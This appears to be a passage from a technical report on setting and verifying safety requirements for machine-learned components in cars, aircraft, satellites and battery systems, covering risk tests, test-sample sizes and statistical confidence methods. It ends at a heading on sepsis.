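For the no-entry sign, suppose the miss rate is 8% on the development data and the gap is at most 2 percentage points. The developers would assume a miss rate of 10%, the maximum that Pai set for the six-detection rule.

EASA warns that such errors are averages, and the earlier calculation with never-seen signs shows how much an average can hide. The concept paper also acknowledges that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis needs further investigation. It does not explain how to derive a requirement on the model from a safety target. Pai's twelve-image formula is meant to fill that gap.

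### The steering limiter

Some designs avoid demanding a high grade from the learned part at all. Werling and colleagues use a lane-keeping system that leaves the driver responsible. Suppose that a learned model finds the lane markings, as in the York study. The system can leave the lane in two ways:

- **With extreme steering.** The driver cannot correct this even with both hands on the wheel, so it needs an ASIL D safeguard. A simple limiter is enough. It caps the steering force, or how sharply the car can steer, whatever the model outputs. The limiter needs no camera, so a team can write it as ordinary code and develop it to ASIL D.
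- **With moderate steering, inside the cap.** The driver will probably correct this, so the controllability rating might be C1, and according to Werling and colleagues the result is usually QM. ISO 26262 then demands nothing special of the lane-keeping function. Engineers still use ISO 21448 to derive an acceptable rate for the whole car, such as one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours, and they can check that on the road.

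The limiter works by giving the driver time. In the York study the car has 0.95 m of space on each side. If a fault pushed it sideways at 8 m/s², it would reach the edge of the lane in about half a second. With a cap of 1 m/s², it would take 1.4 seconds. (Both accelerations are invented.)

Whether one failure per 1,000 hours is safe depends almost entirely on what drivers do with that time. Suppose that 1 driver in 100 fails to correct the drift, the most that C1 allows, and that 1 in 10 uncorrected drifts causes a severe or fatal injury. The result is

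10⁻³ × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour,

nearly seven times the total rate for human drivers in BMW's example. To keep this hazard to a tenth of that total, drivers would have to correct all but 1.5 drifts in 10,000. The C1 rating therefore does not justify the target of one failure per 1,000 hours.

It does not fully justify QM either, because if severity and exposure stay at S3 and E4, a change from C3 to C1 lowers the sum only from 10 to 8, which is still ASIL B. Engineers would also have to argue that moderate departures are less severe, or that drivers can control them so reliably that even C1 is too pessimistic. Both arguments are plausible when a car drifts gently on an empty road, but less plausible when it drifts beside a lorry.

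### When a lower level only moves the risk

The limiter itself is a sound way to lower the demands on the model, because it does not share the model's weaknesses and engineers can verify it completely. They do have to check that the cap still lets the car steer hard enough to stay in its lane on a bend.

The other half of the argument relies on the driver to control the risk, which is sound only if the driver can do so. A test with alert volunteers would not show this, because people come to trust a system that fails once in 1,000 hours. A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds uses up the 1.4 seconds that the limiter provides. Qualcomm's geofence example has the same weakness, since it also avoided special integrity requirements by relying on the driver.

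At Level 3 there is no attentive driver to take on the risk. Werling and colleagues conclude that the separation therefore fails, and that every component that detects or reacts to a dangerous situation has to meet high requirements on both faults and performance.

The modest target for the aircraft's sign detector also depends on pilots looking for signs themselves. If they came to rely on the alert and stopped looking, a missing alert might count as a major failure instead of a minor one, even with the same software, and the limit would fall from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. If the detector's share of that limit stayed the same, it could miss only 2 signs in a million. If misses were independent, the permitted miss rate per image would only fall by about half, from 0.124 to about 0.06. But signs that the detector never sees could make up at most 1 in 500,000 encounters, instead of 1 in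 5,000.

### EASA's two scales

EASA's concept paper addresses reliance on people by grading AI systems twice. The assurance level reflects how much harm a failure could do. It is a DAL for aircraft, or a software assurance level (SWAL) for air traffic management. The AI level describes how work and authority are divided between the system and its user:

| AI level | What the system does | Example |
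|---|---|---|
| 1A | Organises or adds to what the user perceives | Predicting how fast an aircraft will climb |
| 1B | Helps the user choose, but leaves the decision to them | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A | Decides or acts automatically, while the user monitors and can override everything | Continuing a landing at decision height |
| 2B | Takes over some authority and reallocates tasks with the user in real time | A virtual co-pilot |

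The two scales are largely independent. A level 1A display that only highlights other aircraft could still be safety-critical if a pilot relied on it to avoid a collision.

Together, the scales determine which of the concept paper's objectives apply. These objectives include giving numerical bounds on generalisation, detecting inputs outside the operational design domain, and having the system ask the user to cross-check a decision. Depending on the assurance level, an applicant must meet an objective and have the result independently checked, must meet it but needs no independent check, or may choose whether to meet it. Some objectives apply at every AI level, and others only from level 1B, 2A or 2B upwards.

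For the most critical functions, no amount of evidence is sufficient yet. EASA will initially refuse AI components that contain items at DAL A or B, because operational experience is limited and some of the hardest objectives at those levels have no established means of compliance. In air traffic management, it also excludes SWAL 2, even though the concept paper puts that level in the same column as DAL C, which EASA accepts on aircraft. Applicants may not lower the level of individual items inside an AI component, but two separate AI components in one system can have different levels.

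Applicants who cannot meet all the objectives on training or explanations can add a safeguard, such as a monitor that hands over to a conventional backup. The more critical the component and the higher its AI level, the more likely it is to need one. A safeguard cannot make up for an incomplete safety assessment, because engineers use that assessment to find out what the safeguard has to do.

*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, applies the same thinking to AI tools used by aviation companies. A tool may need no approval of its own if someone independently verifies all its output. If people rely on that output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

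### The state of the rules

None of this is binding yet. On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. The proposal covers level 1 and 2 AI that learns from data, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025).

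EASA told the training publisher Halldale that authority is the main basis for classifying systems and that safety impact then adjusts the requirements. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the proposal also initially limits how critical an AI system may be and bans learning during operation. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to granting AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Its position would rule out much of level 2, regardless of the evidence.

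In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened a third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, AI that reasons from explicit knowledge, and level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, by 10 September, EASA had not yet published its responses to comments on the 2025 proposal. It had also not yet issued a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

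The supporting industry standards are late as well. G-34/WG-114, a joint group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, is writing a standard for learned components in aviation. In July 2025, Pai described the industry's guidelines as still in preparation. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues list ISO/IEC TS 22440, which covers AI in safety-related systems generally, as under development in 2026, with a less detailed technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, used in its place until it appears.

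### Three tests of acceptable risk

Levels and limits depend on how much risk is considered acceptable. EASA wants a system with AI to be no riskier than an equivalent traditional system. BMW uses a positive risk balance, which requires the automated car to cause less harm than human drivers. A third test, common in British safety law, requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A company must keep reducing risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth.

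The tests can give different results for the same car. Suppose 100,000 automated cars each drive 400 hours a year (both figures are invented). At the human rate in BMW's example, they would cause 6 severe or fatal injuries a year.

| Test | Comparison | Verdict on a fleet that causes 4 injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Human drivers: 6 a year | Acceptable |
| No worse than an equivalent system | Drivers with conventional emergency braking: 3 a year | Not acceptable |
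| ALARP | A better radar for €20 per car would prevent 1 injury a year for ten years | Not acceptable without the radar |

The radar would cost €2 million and prevent 10 injuries. That cost, €200,000 per injury prevented, would be hard to call grossly disproportionate. But under a positive risk balance, the manufacturer would have no reason to fit the radar.

Werling and colleagues make their test stricter in two ways. They multiply the system's injury rate by a safety factor greater than 1 before comparing it with the human rate. With a factor of 2, the fleet above would fail, because its adjusted rate of 8 is higher than the human rate of 6. They also apply the test separately at each level of injury. In their example, human drivers cause 750 slight injuries, 140 severe ones and 10 deaths per billion hours. A car that caused 400 slight injuries, 100 severe ones and 12 deaths in the same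 time would fail because of the deaths, even though it would hurt far fewer people overall.

The choice of comparison matters just as much. If people seldom crash in traffic jams, a traffic-jam system should have to beat their record in traffic jams, which sets a stricter limit than their average over all driving. Even then, the test compares only total injuries, so a fleet could pass by cutting injuries from 6 to 4 while doubling those to pedestrians, who never chose to use the system, from 1 to 2. A separate limit for pedestrians would prevent this.

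The third issue of EASA's concept paper gives slightly more weight to benefits. According to the essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby.vercel.app, 2026), an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could earn an assurance level one step lower. As the essay describes it, this would reduce the rigour required without loosening the limit on failures. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or go below a fixed floor, and an EASA board would decide each case. This makes sense for a system such as an extra collision warning, where demanding too much evidence could keep a useful product off aircraft. It is harder to reconcile with EASA's statement to the aviation authorities that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", unless strong evidence supports the benefit itself.

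### Should AI have its own integrity levels?

For cars, the integrity level currently makes little difference to how a team develops the learned part. Werling and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 does not vary its methods with the level, so it gives the same AI methods for an ASIL D detector as for an ASIL A one.

Diemert, Millet and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, propose levels that also reflect the difficulty of the task. They rate a task by how varied its inputs are and how open-ended its output is, then combine this rating with the conventional integrity level to get an "AI-SIL", which they use to choose development and verification methods. A model that estimates wear from three temperature readings would then need less rigour than a pedestrian detector at the same conventional level. That seems right, because three temperature readings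 are much easier to cover with tests than the variety of street scenes. EASA's second scale instead measures the system's authority over its user, so a complete scheme might need both measures.

A more basic objection to every such scheme is that more process does not show that a model makes fewer errors. Conventional levels rest on long experience with the methods they prescribe, and learned components have no comparable record. In the braking simulations by Bennaceur and colleagues, one round of retraining worked well and another barely helped. Both rounds would have satisfied a rule that developers must retrain on known failures and document the result.

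One reply is that a careful process finds problems that error rates don't reveal, such as the gaps that Gauerhof and colleagues found in their street dataset. It also makes the error rates more reliable, because wrong labels can make measured rates lower than the true ones.

Defenders of levels can also argue that testing cannot show that a system meets the strictest limits, so only rigour remains. This reply is weaker, because a rigorous process still doesn't measure whether the limits are met. The lack of a good measurement could equally be a reason to keep learned parts out of functions with such limits, as EASA does for now.

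Integrity levels can still be used despite this objection, but it affects what they should prescribe. A higher level could require more independent test recordings, a second team of labellers or a dataset from another city. Each would make the measured error rate more trustworthy, while another signature on the development plan might not.

### How confidence rises with risk

A claim such as "the component fails at most once in 10,000 encounters" can be wrong. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, therefore separate the probability stated in a claim from the confidence that the claim is true. They argue that more critical systems require more confidence. For less critical systems, engineers can use an estimate of confidence to decide when they have done enough.

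A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose the true failure rate would be 1 in 100 if the argument behind the claim turned out to be mistaken. With 95% confidence, the expected failure rate is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006,

six times the claimed rate, and most of it comes from the doubt. To keep the contribution of the doubt no larger than the claimed rate, the team needs 99% confidence. If the limit were 1 in a million, it would need 99.99%. A stricter limit without more confidence therefore achieves little.

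Such confidence is hard to reach because doubts about each part of a safety case add up. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case about whether an AI system could help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven components that all had to hold, so 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each. The safety case that AMLAS produces has a similar structure, with one argument for each of its six stages. If all six have to hold, 95% confidence overall requires about 99.2% confidence in each, including the argument that the test data are sufficient.

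Barrett and colleagues doubt that experts can justify such figures when they have to rely on judgement. They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help, since one could hold if another failed. A detector's safety case could combine test results with a runtime monitor's record, though both would mislead if the same kind of sign fooled the detector and the monitor. A manufacturer could also make a weaker claim. It may be able to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 much more firmly than 1 in 100,000, and can then limit the car's speed or operational design domain until the weaker claim is enough.

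## How much testing shows that a requirement has been met?

A claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, and a claim of 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000. Both figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a component fails each test with probability p. It then passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) if p is small. The 95% upper limit on p is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

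e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

The aircraft's sign detector is allowed to miss at most 2 in 10,000 signs, so it must complete 3/0.0002, or about 15,000, approaches without missing a sign. If the limit is per hour, the same calculation uses hours instead of approaches, so a limit of one failure per 100 million hours requires 300 million hours without a failure.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the 95% means a component with a failure rate above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of producing the clean run. The probability that the tested component meets the limit also depends on what engineers knew beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

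A test can still succeed if the component fails once or twice, but it has to be longer:

| Failures in the test | 95% upper limit | Approaches needed for 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 15,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 23,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 31,500 |

The team has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans for 15,000 approaches but extends the test to 23,700 after seeing one failure, a detector exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

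A detector that meets the requirement can still fail these tests. One that misses 1 sign in 10,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing the shortest test, which is 15,000 approaches without a miss. To have a 95% chance, a detector must miss no more than about 1 sign in 290,000, which is almost 60 times better than the requirement.

### Why nobody can drive far enough

A single car would take about 34,000 years to drive 300 million hours, and 1,000 test cars running day and night would take 34. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing ultra-reliable software would likewise take too long. Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of American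 drivers, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

A company falls into what Werling and colleagues call the "approval trap" when it builds the car first and then tries to measure its failure rate by driving. To avoid this, they propose testing redundant sensors separately, though most of the reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently.

Driving is still a practical test for looser targets. The lane-keeping system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours needs 3,000 hours without a failure, which ten cars could complete in two months at five hours a day each.

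### Where 26,393 images come from

The model requirement for the sign detector is a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, and nobody expects zero misses. Pai therefore uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that a measured average is far from the true one:

P(|measured − true| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable chance of error δ gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

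Pai chooses a tolerance ε of 0.012, half the difference between the required miss rate of 0.1 and the highest tolerable rate of 0.124. He sets δ to 1 in 1,000. Dividing ln 2,000 (about 7.60) by 2 × 0.012² (0.000288) and rounding up shows that the test needs 26,393 independent images. If the detector misses 10% of them, engineers can take its true miss rate to be at most 11.2%. At that rate, if misses were independent, the six-detection rule would leave about 1 sign in 10,000 unconfirmed, which is half the limit.

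The number is conservative because the inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, whatever its distribution. It therefore covers miss rates near 50%, where measurements vary most from one test set to the next. Measurements vary much less near 10%, where the normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, gives about 6,800 images for the same tolerance and chance of error.

The difference in sample size is very large for rare failures. If no failures occurred, 4.6 billion samples would be enough to show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁹. Levy and Perl would need 2 × 10¹⁸ samples with Hoeffding's inequality, about 500 million times as many.

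But Pai's 26,393 images are far too few to show how often the component misses a whole sign, which matters most. At twelve images per approach, they come from only about 2,200 approaches. Even if the component confirmed every sign, the zero-failure rule would give an upper limit of 14 missed signs in 10,000, seven times what the safety target allows. The inequality covers only the average over images and doesn't account for misses clustering within an approach. Pai also requires tests on realistic sequences, but does not calculate how many are needed.

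### What breaks the statistics

Images from the same approach also don't count as independent in the first place. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.5 (an invented figure), twelve images carry as much information as

12 / (1 + 11 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

independent ones. The 26,393 images would then be worth about 4,100, and the team would need around 14,300 approaches to reach the intended precision.

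Whole test runs can be related too, for instance because they take place on the same route in the same weather. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which the result of one test can change the probability that the next one fails. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calculates how this dependence affects the lowest confidence that the evidence can justify. That confidence rises with every test passed if the tests are certain to be independent, but if there is any doubt about this, it rises at first and eventually falls towards zero. Even an unreliable classifier can produce a very long run without a failure if conditions stay easy, so at some point the length of the run becomes a reason for suspicion. Engineers would do better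 to change the conditions than to extend the same test.

Test results can mislead when the test data differ from real use. Suppose a team completes 15,000 daylight approaches without a miss, but 10% of real approaches take place at night. The tests provide no evidence about night approaches, so the overall miss rate could be as high as 10%.

Reusing one test set also weakens the evidence. Suppose developers submit 20 versions of a detector, each with a miss rate exactly at the limit. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and if their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the team can allow each version a 0.25% chance, which doubles the test to about 30,000 approaches. This correction works only if the developers learn nothing except whether a version passed. Once they have seen the failures, they can tune the next version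 to those signs, and the team needs new test data.

Even a sound test result goes out of date when the mix of inputs changes, for instance with a new airport sign design or a change of season. Pai therefore wants engineers to consider how long the mix is likely to remain stable.

### Counting what engineers already know

The zero-failure rule does not use evidence from before the test. Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate based on earlier evidence, and update it with the test results. This is dangerous when there are few or no failures, because the answer then depends heavily on the prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that the extra assumptions in a complete prior risk "dangerously unsound reasoning".

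Its alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, asks engineers only for statements they can justify. For example, they might be 90% confident, before testing, that the sign detector misses no more than 2 signs in 100,000. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least confidence in the component. Here it puts the remaining 10% just above the limit of 2 in 10,000, where failures are hardest to notice. With a prior confidence c in a strict target q, the number of clean tests needed for 95% confidence in a looser limit p is about

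n = ln(19(1 − c)/c) / (p − q).

| Confidence in 2 in 100,000 before testing | Clean approaches for 95% confidence in 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16,400 |
| 70% | 11,600 |
| 90% | 4,200 |

With strong prior evidence, the test needs little more than a quarter of the 15,000 approaches, but prior confidence of 50% doesn't reduce the number at all. The evidence might come from earlier tests, similar products or a rigorous development process, but someone has to turn it into a percentage. Salako and Muhammad recommend using formal methods to elicit expert judgement, and repeating the calculation with other defensible percentages.

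They also show how badly a single failure can damage the case. Their example is a monitor that decides whether a car's planned movement is safe. Before testing, the assessors are 90% confident that it makes at most 1.09 wrong decisions in 10 billion. It then makes about 900 billion correct decisions followed by one wrong one. How many more correct decisions would restore 95% confidence depends on what the assessors know:

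- If the log records only that a failure occurred, about 10 billion.
- If it also records whether the monitor missed a danger or intervened needlessly, and the assessors have evidence that even a good monitor sometimes makes each error, about 10 trillion.
- If the log records the type but the assessors have no such evidence, no number is enough.

In the last case, a good monitor might almost never make that type of error, so seeing one strongly suggests that the monitor is bad. The less detailed log therefore supports a more optimistic conclusion about the same behaviour. When a log doesn't record error types, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the lowest confidence. It would be better to require the log to record the types.

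### Weighting tests by how the system is used

An operational profile specifies how often each kind of input occurs in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use one to estimate the probability that a classifier will misclassify its next input. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often an input falls into each, and test the classifier on many slightly different inputs from each cell. To get the estimate, they multiply each cell's frequency by its error rate and add the results.

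The paper's simplest example classifies points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The classifier was wrong on 1.8% of ordinary test points, but the method estimated an error rate of only 0.49%, with a 97.5% upper limit of 0.4899%. That limit is suspiciously close to the estimate. If the listed variance of 0.000004 is correct, the paper's formula gives an upper limit of 0.88%. The printed limit follows only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

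The gap between 1.8% and 0.49% also needs an explanation, because if the test points follow the profile, 1.8% is already a fair estimate of the error rate. One possible cause is that the method assumes the classifier's most frequent answer is correct in cells without labelled data. A region where the classifier is always wrong would count as error-free. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest paying people to label such regions, which would be most useful where the profile predicts heavy use.

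The method makes seven assumptions, including that the dataset represents real use and that the estimates for different cells are independent. It is harder to apply to images because the number of cells becomes very large. For an underwater robot, the researchers compressed each image into eight numbers, estimated the profile from those, and tested only a random sample of cells.

### Lower bounds from conformal prediction

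Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers, such as "stop sign or no-entry sign". Developers use held-out examples to make the sets just large enough to contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases. Pai, Scheerer, Take and Klamroth (2024) use the technique in *Quantifying Lower Reliability Bounds of Deep Neural Networks* to derive lower bounds on a network's reliability.

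Such a bound is an average over all the held-out data the developers might have drawn. Suppose they have 1,000 held-out images and make the prediction sets large enough to contain the right answer for all of them. On average, the sets will miss the right answer for at most 1 new image in 1,001. But the images they drew may have been unusually easy, so they can claim with 95% confidence only that their own sets miss at most 3 in 1,000, which is the same limit the zero-failure rule gives.

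Training-conditional conformal prediction, a version of the technique, is meant to cover a single collection. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025) argues that it does not give valid safety guarantees when certifiers use it to estimate a failure rate, and that ordinary confidence intervals suit the task better. In either case, the new images have to come from the same source as the held-out ones, so the technique does not account for drift.

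### Doubt about the evidence itself

All these limits describe uncertainty from having too few tests. They leave out the possibility that the test data are unrepresentative or the labels wrong. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, include such doubts by using subjective logic, which splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three add up to 1. After r successes and s failures, they are usually

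belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

A detector that finds 980 of 1,000 pedestrians therefore gets a belief of 0.978, a disbelief of 0.020 and an uncertainty of 0.002. If engineers place only 90% trust in the test data, a standard rule multiplies belief and disbelief by 0.9 and moves the rest to uncertainty, which rises to 0.10. A million more images from the same source would leave it at about 0.10, so the team's money would be better spent on checking the data, or on a different source, than on a longer test.

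Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety* gives an example with a measured recall of 98%. Allowing for measurement uncertainty lowers the cautious estimate to 96%, and including what is known about the model's calibration lowers it to about 95%. The miss rate that engineers must plan for rises from 2% to about 5%, which could easily violate a requirement that the measured figure met.

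The 90% in the pedestrian example is a judgement. The logic cannot make it more accurate, but it makes the figure explicit, so a reviewer can challenge it.

### After release

Cars in use collect evidence much faster than test cars do. The fleet of 100,000 cars in the earlier comparison drives 40 million hours a year, so it would reach 300 million in seven and a half years. But customers and pedestrians bear the risk in the meantime.

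Salako and Muhammad describe one answer, a staged release in which a small fleet builds up evidence before a larger one follows. After 3,000 hours without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 hours. If each stage adds 10% to the total hours so far, a fleet whose failure rate is within the current limit can expect at most 0.3 failures per stage. Getting from 3,000 to 300 million hours this way takes 121 stages, or about ten years at one stage a month. Doubling the total at each stage takes only 17 stages, but the fleet could expect up to three failures in each.

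Field data count only if someone can tell whether the system was right. When a safety monitor lets a car continue, what happens next usually shows whether that was the right decision. When the monitor brakes, it changes what happens next, so analysts have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, and the result depends on the simulation. Salako and Muhammad give an illustrative log of 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions, with two missed dangers and two needless interventions. If the decisions were independent, the 95% upper limit on the rate of missed dangers would be 1 in 7,900 decisions.

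Software updates interrupt this accumulation. Levy and Perl require a new certificate, based on new samples, after every material update. If the manufacturer updates the 100,000 cars every month, the fleet drives about 3.3 million hours on each version, enough to support a limit of 1 failure in 1.1 million hours, which is 90 times looser than 1 in 100 million. To reuse evidence from the old version, engineers must argue that the new one is no worse, and Salako and Muhammad cite methods that turn such an argument into a confidence figure. The argument has to cover more than average performance, because a retrained model, like a converted one, can miss signs that the earlier version found.

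Monitoring can also show that a requirement was wrong. Werling and colleagues note that, under ISO 21448, manufacturers are expected to feed what they learn on the road back into development. The example car's limit of 1 failure in 200,000 encounters was based on the assumption that someone steps into its path every 10 hours. If the fleet records one such encounter every 5 hours, the limit tightens to 1 in 400,000, and 600,000 test encounters without a failure are no longer enough. The team would need 1.2 million, a better detector or a narrower operational design domain. Dong and colleagues propose updating the operational profile from incoming data, which need not be labelled, and using a detector for sudden changes.

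Field data can show that a strict target has been missed much sooner than they can show that it has been met. If the cars met a target of 1 failure in 100 million hours, the expected number of failures across the fleet in its first year would be 0.4. The chance of three or more would be less than 1%, so three failures that year would give the manufacturer good reason to reopen the safety case, more than six years before a failure-free record could have shown that the cars met the target.

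## What have applications in medicine, space, rail and battery management shown?

Few published projects outside road vehicles and aviation have traced a requirement from a hazard through to test results. The most complete example is a satellite service that looks for wildfires. A battery study and two hospital studies cover some of these steps, and work in rail has barely started.

### Wildfire alerts from orbit

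The University of York's *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)* describes a wildfire service that is the space half of a demonstration project called ACTIONS. Eight small satellites photograph the ground, and a neural network on board marks the pixels that show fire. Each satellite sends a short text alert instead of the image, so 30 alerts reach the ground in 0.12 seconds, while 30 images would take eight minutes.

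*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applied AMLAS to the wildfire detection network. The two hazards are that emergency services miss a fire and that they respond to one that doesn't exist.

| System requirement | Model requirement |
|---|---|
| Locate a fire to within 200 m | Every marked point is less than 6 pixels (180 m) outside the real fire |
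| Inform the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | None, because this depends on orbits and communications |
| Identify 95% of the active fires that the camera captures | Identify 95% of the fires that exceed a published intensity threshold |
| Raise no more false alerts than the current service, which averages 52 a month | Report a fire where there is none at most 52 times a month |

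A robustness requirement applies the same limits across land types, fire sizes, cloud cover, times of day and seasons.

The first row does convert metres to pixels, but it assigns nearly all of the allowed error to the model. Only 20 m remains for errors in the satellite's position and aim, and from 450 km up, an aiming error of 0.0025 degrees uses all of that. The row also applies the full 95% to the model, which leaves no margin for alerts lost on the way to the ground.

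The 95% and the 52 false alerts both come from FIRMS, NASA's existing fire information service. The 52 is a monthly average for the whole United States, but the planned area of use is Oregon, about 3% of the country. If false alerts were spread evenly, FIRMS would raise one or two a month in Oregon.

It is reasonable to leave the three-hour limit to the system, but that does not make the limit achievable. Together, the eight satellites complete about 122 orbits a day, and each photographs a strip at most 32.5 km wide. They will photograph a given place in Oregon in daylight about once a week unless operators aim them at it. The robustness requirement also excludes night images, so the network is not required to find a fire that starts after dark until morning. Neither problem affects the 95% figure, which covers only fires that the camera captures.

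### What the wildfire tests measured

The developers first tested the network on 1,000 small image tiles. It missed the fire in 8 tiles and made no false reports. Hawkins and colleagues report this as finding 99.2% of visible fires, which is correct only if every tile contained a fire. If half did, the figure would be 98.4%.

The absence of false reports is weaker evidence than it seems. The developers counted a false report only if the overlap score for the area without fire fell below 0.99. A tile has 48 × 48, or 2,304, pixels, so in a tile with no fire, the network could mark 23 pixels, about two hectares, as burning without this counting as a false report. The service is supposed to detect real fires as small as one pixel. Even if the network made no errors at all in 1,000 tiles, its true rate of false reports could still be 3 in 1,000, or about four in every full camera frame.

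A separate team then chose verification images from five regions, including Greater Tokyo and the Canadian prairies. Every urban image failed, with many false detections. One other image failed because the marked area was in the wrong place, which the researchers could not explain.

The urban failures may have started in the data requirements. The developers knew that their training labels could wrongly mark intense heat in cities as fire. But the labelling requirement is that images with fires must be correctly labelled, and its rationale mentions only fires without a label. No listed requirement clearly forbids labelling a hot factory roof as a fire. The researchers responded by recording that the model is unsuitable for urban areas. This restriction is easy to enforce because a satellite's position is known, but it withdraws the service from the places where most people live.

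The last test ran the network on simulated satellite hardware, using real images of Oregon. No reliable record existed of which fires were burning at the moment of each image, so the researchers judged the 921 detections by eye, using three sets of rules:

| Rules for doubtful cases | Missed fires | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

The miss rate is below 1% under any of the rules, well within the 5% allowed. The limit on false alerts is 52 per month, but the counts appear to come from a single pass. Hawkins and colleagues write that the model "marginally missed" this limit under the critical rules, but two such passes would exceed it even under the moderate rules. Under the moderate rules, false alerts make up about 3% of detections, compared with 1% for FIRMS.

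The satellites were not yet carrying the network when the study appeared, so it has no evidence about fires caught earlier or homes saved.

### A battery gauge with a guard

An electric car's battery management system has to estimate the state of charge, the percentage of capacity that remains. If the estimate is too low while the car is charging, the charger may continue past the safe limit, and the battery can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) examined a neural network that estimates the state of charge from voltage, current and temperature.

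The researchers use a "safety cage" to divide the work between two standards. A simple monitor, written as ordinary code, watches voltage and temperature and can block the network's output before the battery overheats. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network, and ISO 26262 covers the monitor and the rest of the function. The researchers leave out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors such as cameras.

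This frees the network from the strictest requirements only if the monitor can intervene in every dangerous failure. Otherwise, as Skoglund and colleagues point out, safety still depends partly on the network. The network and monitor may also fail together. Both use voltage, so unless they have separate sensors, one bad reading could cause errors in both.

The experiment tested how the network reacts to corrupted inputs. The software scales each reading to between 0 and 1 and stores it as 64 bits. The researchers forced one bit at a time to stay at 0 or 1. Voltage faults changed the network's estimates most and temperature faults changed them least, although forcing bits to 0 distorted the temperature data most. An engineer who ranked the sensors by the size of their data errors would therefore have protected the temperature sensor before the voltage sensor, which mattered more to the estimates.

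The effect also depended on the battery's charge. One stuck bit in the voltage mattered only below 44% charge, because forcing that bit to 1 leaves a reading of 0.8 unchanged but turns 0.4 into 1.6. A range check would catch the 1.6, because no valid reading exceeds 1. Forcing the same bit to 0 turns 0.8 into 0.2, which is within the valid range, so the monitor would need to compare sensors or detect the sudden change.

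The researchers set no limit on the error, so the network could not fail any test in the study. They could have set a simple limit. If charging stops at an estimated 90% and the battery must never exceed 100%, the estimate may be at most 10 percentage points too low. They also measured error by absolute deviation and root mean squared error, which don't show whether an estimate is too high or too low, although low estimates cause the worst hazard. They compared the corrupted estimates with the network's own earlier estimates rather than the true charge.

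The training data consist of six discharge cycles, but overcharging happens during charging. Skoglund and colleagues expect the results to be illustrative of charging too, and leave testing the monitor to later work.

### Sepsis: a requirement to be like the doctors

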